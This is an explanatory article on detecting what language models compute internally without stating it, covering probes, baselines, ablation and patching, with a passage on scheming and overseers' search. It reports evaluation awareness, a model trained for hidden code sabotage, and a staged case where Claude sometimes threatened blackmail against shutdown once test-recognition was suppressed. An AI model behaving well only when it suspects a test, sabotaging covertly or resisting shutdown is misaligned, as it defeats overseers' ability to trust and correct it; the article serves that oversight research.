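# Detecting what a language model computes but never expresses

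## What a language model can compute without saying so

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next word. It writes answers, essays and programs by repeating this step, adding each chosen word to the text. The people who oversee these models judge them mostly by that writing. But the network computes far more than the writing shows. Researchers have found intermediate results inside models that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as a rhyme chosen before its line begins or a sign that the input is probably a test. Content is *unverbalized* if the model's internal state represents it but the text the model produces never states it.

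### From text to activations to words

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each. This list starts the token's residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream holds little beyond the token's identity. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple artificial neurons, processes the updated stream.

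The numbers held at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ are an *activation*, written $h_{\ell,t}$. One step up the stack looks like this:

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + (\text{what layer } \ell+1 \text{ computes from } h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

So information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which yields the *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but that reasoning is also output, sampled in the same way.

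A language model computes far more than it outputs. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the open models that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) study in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, it therefore computes about 131 million numbers before it picks the first word of its answer from a list. Unstated computation can happen in the middle layers, as a step whose result is the only part that reaches the logits. It can also happen at earlier positions, where attention can still retrieve the results hundreds of words later. Some of what a model has learned stays in its weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, and does not appear in its activations on a given input.

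### Four cases

The simplest case is an intermediate step that the answer depends on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas, but inside the model they found features (patterns in the activations that respond to one concept) for Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended partly on the unstated step, although the model also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

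A model can also compute something that doesn't affect its current output but could affect a later one. In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. They read its activations with a lens, a fixed linear map that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the copied sentence contained no arithmetic. If the next message had asked for the result, Claude would presumably have used the seven to answer.

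Dormant knowledge is different again, because the model doesn't compute it on the given input. The same Anthropic work used four prompts that asked for France's capital, language, continent and currency. Replacing the model's internal pattern for France with the one for China changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Several separate look-ups therefore use the same country pattern, and the currency look-up probably doesn't run until a question requires it. If so, no method of reading the activations on the capital question would find the euro.

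Finally, a model may hold information that affects no output on any input. The clearest example comes from toy models. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a numerical task and found that the last activation still contained copies of earlier inputs, left over from lower layers, which only the unembedding removed. No other layer or position reads the last activation, so whatever the unembedding discards from it can't affect the output, even if the same values were useful in lower layers.

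Inert leftovers of that kind could be deleted without changing any output, so they need not worry an overseer, meaning whoever decides whether a model is safe to use. However, a classifier trained on activations may pick them up and raise a false alarm. The other kinds of unstated computation can matter a great deal. If an unstated step shapes the answer, the reasons the model writes down are incomplete. A computation that is idle now may reveal a disposition that affects the model's behavior elsewhere. Anthropic applied its lens to a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the model's output looked unremarkable, but the lens showed the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response. Nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model. Dormant knowledge matters because someone may one day ask for it, and monitoring ordinary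 traffic would not reveal it beforehand.

If a computation has an effect only on rare inputs, a finite set of tests can miss them, and the computation will then look exactly like one that never has an effect. A finding of "no effect" therefore applies only to the inputs tested.

### Evaluation awareness

The most common example in safety work is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that its input is probably a test and not real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, credit the term to a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the unverbalized form as an internal state that reflects the recognition of a test but does not cause the model to produce words acknowledging it. Under this definition, the state may still affect the model's behavior in other ways.

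Anthropic reports a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, the model never resorted to blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on an unstated judgement that the scenario was a test.

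Heidari and colleagues gave six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters prompts from an honesty benchmark, and had another language model grade each answer for signs that the model was aware of being tested. The grader found no such signs in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, distinguished benchmark prompts from real users' messages better than chance in all six models. Benchmark questions and chat logs also differ in style, so some of that separation may reflect style rather than recognition of a test.

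### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a model can settle something early without stating it comes from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic published in March 2025. Given a first line ending in "had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find what led to "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features, most of which respond to something a person can name. They traced the word back to the newline token before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. They had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyme only when it reached the end.

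A trace through a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, "habit" became the likely ending, and the words leading up to it changed to fit. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect on the final word.

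The team acknowledged that its evidence had limits. It found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because its features missed some or because the model does not always plan. Its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Because the model is closed, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the work, although the company later got a similar result with its lens.

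Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) later used simpler tools to test 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *What's the Plan?*. They took the average activation near the end of first lines in one rhyme family, subtracted the average for another family, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This steered the rhyme of the next line about as reliably as the models rhyme unaided. To test whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, they then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model complete the line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up.

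*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write the later word and to choose preceding words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme. The larger ones switched to it about 40% of the time, but the lines they wrote under steering suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The two groups agree that the rhyme is often in place early, but disagree about whether open models of this size fit the rest of the line to it. Scale clearly helps. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes for the rhyme were more accurate at the newline than at the first word after it, and in the Gemma-3 family that gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

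### Why training on outputs produces hidden work

Pretraining scores a model only on its predictions. At each position in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is high if the true token got a low probability, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. It is not obvious why this should ever lead a model to compute something at position $i$ that doesn't help predict token $i+1$.

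Part of the answer is that attention lets later positions read earlier ones. The loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ therefore depends on what the model computed at every earlier position $i$. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the full training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

and the terms with $j > i$ reward work that position $i$ does for the benefit of later tokens. Wu and colleagues call such work *pre-caching*. They set it against a duller explanation, *breadcrumbs*, on which the features that help with the next token simply happen to help later as well.

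They cut the terms with $j > i$ out of training and measured how much worse the resulting "myopic" model performed. In the toy task, each position receives a random number $x$, and the model must occasionally output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. This is much easier if the model computes each sine when its number arrives. The ordinary model learned to do so even when the sum was due at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, only slightly better than the 1.26 it would have scored by always answering zero. On real text the effect was much smaller. GPT-2, a small model of 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that had no access to earlier tokens. Breadcrumbs accounted for most of GPT-2's benefit from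 earlier tokens, though the share of pre-caching grew in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another source of unused computation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so computations learned where they are useful also run where they are not. The researchers split the training signal exactly into direct, pre-caching and shared parts, and tracked each while training a small model on the board game Othello. The direct part did not measurably push the model to represent squares with no bearing on the next legal move. The model still represented these squares, though less well than the squares that mattered, and the shared part contributed most of the push (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on their scale, against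 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching). Much of what a model computes but never uses may be a by-product of this sharing, with no purpose for the input at hand.

In Gemma 2, a Google model, the features most useful for predicting tokens further ahead tended to be less pre-cached than others. Therefore, being able to predict a future word from an activation does not show that the model prepared that word in advance.

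Inferences about the situation are a further source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between unseen states and emit a token at each move. The best possible predictor of such a sequence keeps a *belief state* $\eta$, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token $x$:

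$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ holds the machine's probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Two belief states can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for what follows. A model that tracked only next-token odds could merge them. One of the machines emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, which gives 36 belief states, many of them with the same next-token odds. The distances between the model's internal representations matched the distances between belief states far better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.95 versus 0.31, where 1 is a perfect fit). This information was missing from the final layer but could be recovered from all the layers together, which shows that the model had computed it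 and then dropped it before the output.

These were toy languages, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the result need not carry over to a natural one. Balcells and colleagues addressed part of this concern. Their inputs were still not English, but they tested six ordinary open language models that had never been trained for the task. They fed the models long strings of letters from 40 such machines, and linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the belief state with an unrelated one spoiled the predictions, so the models were using it. In most cases, a simple readout trained on the activations also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did.

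Evaluation awareness fits the same pattern. The text that follows an exam question tends to differ from the text that follows a user's message, so guessing which one it is reading helps a model predict what comes next on some inputs. That would explain why Heidari and colleagues could already separate the two in base models, which have had no training as assistants. Fine-tuning on example answers made the distinction clearer, and later training stages left the direction that represents it almost unchanged.

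### What holds it back

However, a model has a fixed number of layers and each activation a fixed number of entries, so capacity taken up by unused work is not available for predicting the next token. This tradeoff appears in GPT-2, where the myopic model of Wu and colleagues predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, when there is little past text to draw on. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn and that models learn it only after they have exhausted easier ways to reduce their loss. How far a model looks ahead also seems to depend on what helps with the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before an output mainly concerned the next few tokens when the task was a formal grammar, but reached much further when the task was finding a path.

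Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan than ordinary pretraining does. In pretraining, the correct token always comes next, however badly the model prepared for it. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from whatever it wrote, including any mistakes caused by poor preparation.

Scheming, in which a model performs well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, is the hidden computation that overseers would most like to rule out. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) put the chance of this at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained with the methods of the time. One of the main arguments that scheming is unlikely is that it takes extra computation. A schemer has to work out that behaving well in training serves its goal and keep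 checking whether the moment to act has come. If it also sabotages work, it must hide the sabotage. Carlsmith gave a rough figure for the first of these tasks. If a model can take 10,000 sequential steps on each input and the reasoning takes ten of them, that reasoning uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward.

Carlsmith thought that the extra computation scheming requires probably outweighs the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal, but that the difference is so small that noise in training, or choices such as when to stop, could easily swamp it. A later essay, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, guesses that the extra computation does not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It predicts that training would not remove a short passage of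 scheming at the start of the written reasoning. Ten steps of scheming inside the network would take less computation than any written passage.

None of these figures was measured on a scheming model. The toy transformer is at least experimental evidence. It computed sines at every position although nine in ten went unused, and the occasional use was enough for training to preserve the computation. But the model was small and had little else to compute, so the result is weak evidence of how sparing a large model must be with its capacity. Still, an overseer cannot assume that training has removed every computation the output does not need.

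### The overseer's task

The remaining option is to search, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to decide what evidence would show that the model computed a given thing on a given input and that its output does not reveal it. Without a standard fixed in advance, every word that a lens produces looks like a discovery. The second step is to work out what the model could compute silently. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down, so any longer computation would have to use the written text. The third step is the search itself, which uses activations to find what is active on the inputs examined, and prompts or further training to find what is dormant in the weights. The last step is to record which inputs, layers and concepts the search did not cover.

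## Showing that a model computed something its output does not reveal

The probes of Heidari and colleagues may have relied partly on style to tell benchmark prompts from real messages. Probes can mislead in other ways too. Someone who reads the answer carefully may be able to find the information there, or the probe may have learned to do the task itself if it had enough training examples. A claim of hidden computation therefore requires showing that a simple reader can get the information more easily from the activations than from the prompt, the answer or the logits. Showing that the model uses the information requires a different kind of experiment.

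### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this comparison on a task with exact labels. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers carried no information about validity.

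The logits did carry some. If the model may only choose between the two answer words, its choice depends on one number, the margin:

$$m = u \cdot h, \qquad \text{answer} = \begin{cases}\text{YES} & \text{if } m > 0\\ \text{NO} & \text{if } m < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the final activation, and $u$ is the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO, so the margin $m$ is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. It was above zero on all 1,200 items but tended to be higher when the conclusion was valid.

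The usual measure of such a tendency is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn valid item scores higher than a randomly drawn invalid one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The margin had an AUC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the activations at layer 18 reached 0.964.

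The items came from 30 patterns of proof, each written for 20 topics. The researchers trained the probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, for each pattern in turn, so it could not score well by recognising a pattern from training. Baselines that used only the text did worse. Word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder scored 0.642.

But the probe also picked up cues other than logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe on the model's activations still reached 0.817, since a negated sentence often sounds wrong by itself. Edits that kept the same words and only swapped who did what to whom give better evidence. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. So on those items, at least, the model had checked the conclusion against the premises.

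### Three diagnoses

If a model's answers are uninformative, the margin and the probe together show what went wrong.

When the margin ranks the items well, the verdict has reached the output and only the threshold is wrong. In the 0.6B model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues replaced the zero threshold with a single fitted number, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on proof patterns left out of the fit. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the items are valid, gave the same result. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, while leaving the ranking of the items largely unchanged.

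When the probe does well and the margin's AUC is near 0.5, the model has computed a verdict that its readout does not capture. Changing the threshold cannot help, so an overseer needs the activations. In the 0.6B model this was a smaller part of the problem, accounting for 0.076 of AUC. In the 8B model the probe's advantage fell to 0.008, with a 95% interval that starts at zero. However, the 8B model's margin already scored 0.980, so the advantage could be at most 0.02. The probe removed about two thirds of the margin's remaining ranking error in the small model and about 40% in the large one, a less steep decline than in the raw gaps.

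When both scores are low, the probe has found no verdict. Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to check that their method can return this result. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the candidate alone doesn't show whether it is correct (AUC 0.500). On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6B model again answered YES every time, and neither the margin nor the probe did much better than chance, probably because the model cannot follow such a path without writing anything down. On paths of two or three steps, a partial verdict appeared.

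| Task and model | Written answers | Margin (AUC) | Probe (AUC) | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6B | 50.0% correct | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Logic, 4B | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Logic, 8B | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |
| Maze, 2–3 steps, 0.6B | YES to all | 0.587 | 0.704 | – |
| Maze, 4–6 steps, 0.6B | YES to all | 0.538 | 0.581 | – |

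The 8B model gave worse written answers than the 4B model because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. None of the diagnoses explains one further result. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.97, so the margin carries nearly all the information needed to separate the two cases, but a search only for scores above 0.5 would miss it.

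Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what the literature calls hidden knowledge is already in the logits. It would still be hidden from an overseer who sees only text, because 1,200 identical answers would not reveal it. The margin between the two answer words' logits also exists only because the prompt asks for the verdict. If a model silently recognises a test while writing code, there is no such pair of words to compare. The overseer can add the question to the prompt, but the model may then work out the answer only because of the question.

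### Why written answers cannot settle the question

Much of the earlier evidence came from a looser design, in which a model writes a free answer and a probe predicts from its activations whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tested this design by asking models to write the conclusions themselves. A baseline using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes. For the 4B model, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so bad answers were easy to recognize from the text alone.

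The labels were also a problem. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while two language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends on surface features of the answer, so a probe can predict it from any activation that reflects those features and can appear to have found an internal sense of correctness. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, also outperformed every probe on activations from before the answer began. The activations may still contain a judgment of correctness in this setting, but the design can't show it.

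Other studies confirm that the result depends on the choice of baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 AUC. Its lead over a baseline fitted to the entropy of the output, which measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next, was only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). *Structured but Silent* (2026), however, found a larger advantage over text baselines. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes for the capabilities that a request calls for were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers, including one built on sentence embeddings.

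A less obvious baseline is a probe trained on another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On questions that only one model answered correctly, a model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Such probes therefore mostly detect how hard the question is.

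### What it means for information to be in an activation

In all these comparisons, an activation is a fixed function of the prompt, so in the sense of classical information theory it cannot contain any information about validity that the prompt lacks. A powerful enough reader could work out validity from the premises, and the model only makes that information easier to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains its plain text in full but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much access to $X$ improves the best prediction of $Y$ within that class:

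$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average surprise that any allowed predictor can achieve, and $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees nothing. The difference is the *$\mathcal{V}$-information*. Unlike classical information, it can grow through computation, such as decrypting the message. It grew across the layers of the 0.6B model, where probes for validity scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16.

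"The model computed $Y$" can then be tested as the claim that $Y$ is more usable in the activations than in the text for a stated class of readers. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on a baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the activation, then subtracts the first score from the second to measure what the activation adds. This is fairer than comparing a probe on the activation alone with one on $B$ alone, because the activation may contain only information that $B$ lacks and could therefore score lower on its own.

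The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ remains a judgement. A class that is too weak misses information stored in a complicated form, while one that is too strong can learn the task itself, so its accuracy is wrongly credited to the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for the second error. It gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared. No language model represents these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called *selectivity*, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore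 weak evidence about ELMo, since the network learned random labels almost as well.

A control task detects only memorisation. A probe that relies on the style of the prompt would pass it easily, so a control task can't replace the text baselines.

### From decodable to used

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

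Ablation tests whether a model uses information by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Deleting the directions for broad parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting as many random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. BERT therefore relied on the part-of-speech information. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

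A drop in accuracy has to be compared with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the 738 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it by 82. The null result for phrases also needs care, because it held for words that BERT could see but not for masked words, which BERT learns to predict in training. For masked words, deleting the directions for phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

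An ablation can also miss a copy of the information or remove unrelated information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness and selectivity, and combines the scores so that an intervention that does nothing, though perfectly selective, gets no credit.

A probe may draw on information that the model uses and on much that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two lists shared only about 12% of their top entries. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, deleting 16 that ranked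 high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is expected, since the team chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful finding is the small effect of the features that ranked high only for the probe.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. If it changes the output in the expected way, the model *can* respond to that direction, though it may not have done so on its own. Failure proves even less, because the best direction for detecting a concept is usually a poor choice for changing it. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ the spread of activations within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the directions

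$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that detects the concept well and leans away from noisy directions, while a large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in averages. Directions closer to the plain difference worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So the probe's direction may steer badly even if the model uses the concept. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a signal of correctness on medical questions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but steering with fixed directions did not correct the model's errors.

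Patching is more controlled, because the replacement values come from a real run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Everything that the two prompts share stays fixed. Putting a correct activation into a failing run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and putting a wrong one into a successful run tests whether the original was *necessary*.

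The two tests can give different results. If a model needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, even though breaking A ruins the result. If either A or B is enough, breaking A has no effect, even though the model was using A. Real models do have backup components that take over when researchers disable another. A patch also tests only what differs between its two prompts.

Patching part of an activation introduces another error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two components. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second can affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along such a direction activates the dormant component, so the output changes through a route the model was not using.

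Training the direction for maximum effect is likely to exaggerate its effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched one learned direction of the last activation before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a film review as input. The answer moved three times as far as it did when they patched the whole activation. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of switching the entire input. Patching the whole activation requires no training, so it is a good baseline for any learned patch.

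### How much stays hidden

The main evidence against the deflationary reading of Villuri and colleagues is a study of facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who married whom or which company makes a vehicle. For each question they sampled about 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every candidate. Knowledge, on their definition, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer $a$ outscores the wrong answer $\tilde a$:

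$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. They compared a linear probe with three scores taken from the model's output probabilities. The best of these was the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the candidate was correct. The probe still measured 40% more knowledge on average, 57% more in Gemma and 14% more in Llama. In 9% of the questions it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

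A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because $K$ depends only on how answers to the same question rank against each other. $K$ is close to an AUC computed within each question, so the two can be roughly compared. On the same relative scale, the probe's advantage over the margin in the logic task was about 9% at 0.6B and 1% at 8B. On the short mazes it was 20%, more than Gekhman and colleagues found for Llama. The claim that nearly everything is in the logits therefore rests on the logic task and does not hold for the short mazes in the same study.

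The 40% is probably too high. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. The definition also counts ties as failures, and probabilities near 1 tie easily. In one example, the model gave "True" the same probability, 0.980, for the correct "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group". Whether a model ever produces an answer also depends on the prompt. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), written reasoning lets models produce correct answers that are practically unreachable without it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that apparent hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context.

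*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found that models of up to 72 billion parameters seem to compute answers that their Yes/No output does not reveal. Its 80 questions described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, a probe recovered the answer supported by the description at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' Yes/No answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Rescaling the Yes/No probabilities barely helped. But when the question offered the two causal directions as options A and B, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 99%, so an overseer could have got the answer by changing the question format, without examining the model's internals. Ding and Zhang also concede that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question.

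These studies suggest that when a prompt asks directly for a verdict, the model's verdict can usually be found in the logits or by asking a better question. These two methods miss more in factual recall, though how much is uncertain. Villuri and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, used only synthetic English tasks, and did not intervene on the activations. None of these studies covers a frontier model or a computation that the model has reason to conceal.

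### Baselines to beat

A probe supports a claim of hidden computation if it beats each of these on new kinds of input, not only on new items of the same kind:

- a classifier that sees only the prompt's text and learns from the same labels;
- for written answers, a classifier on visible features such as length and format, with labels that do not come from keyword matching;
- the logits, meaning both the margin between possible answers with a refitted threshold and the entropy of the output;
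- the model's own answer when the question takes another form, such as a choice between A and B;
- a different model's activations on the same inputs, scored where the two models' results differ;
- the same probe trained on random labels.

Showing that the model *uses* the information also requires an intervention that has a larger effect than removing the same number of random directions. If the intervention patches a learned direction, its effect should be no larger than that of patching the whole activation.

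## Measuring how much a model can work out before it writes

Each test in the previous section checks for one suspected computation. To decide which computations to suspect, an overseer must estimate how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. The architecture sets an upper limit on the number of sequential steps, and tasks that the model must answer immediately show how much reasoning it can do in practice.

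### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In a forward pass (one run through the layers), information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. A chain of steps that each need the previous step's result therefore has to end at the top layer. A longer prompt lets the model work at more positions in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Only a written token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom for the next pass.

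Counting layers is a crude way to measure this limit, because nobody has fixed how much work one "layer" may contain. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead, a measure from complexity theory. They rewrite the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one. The depth of the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes is

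$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

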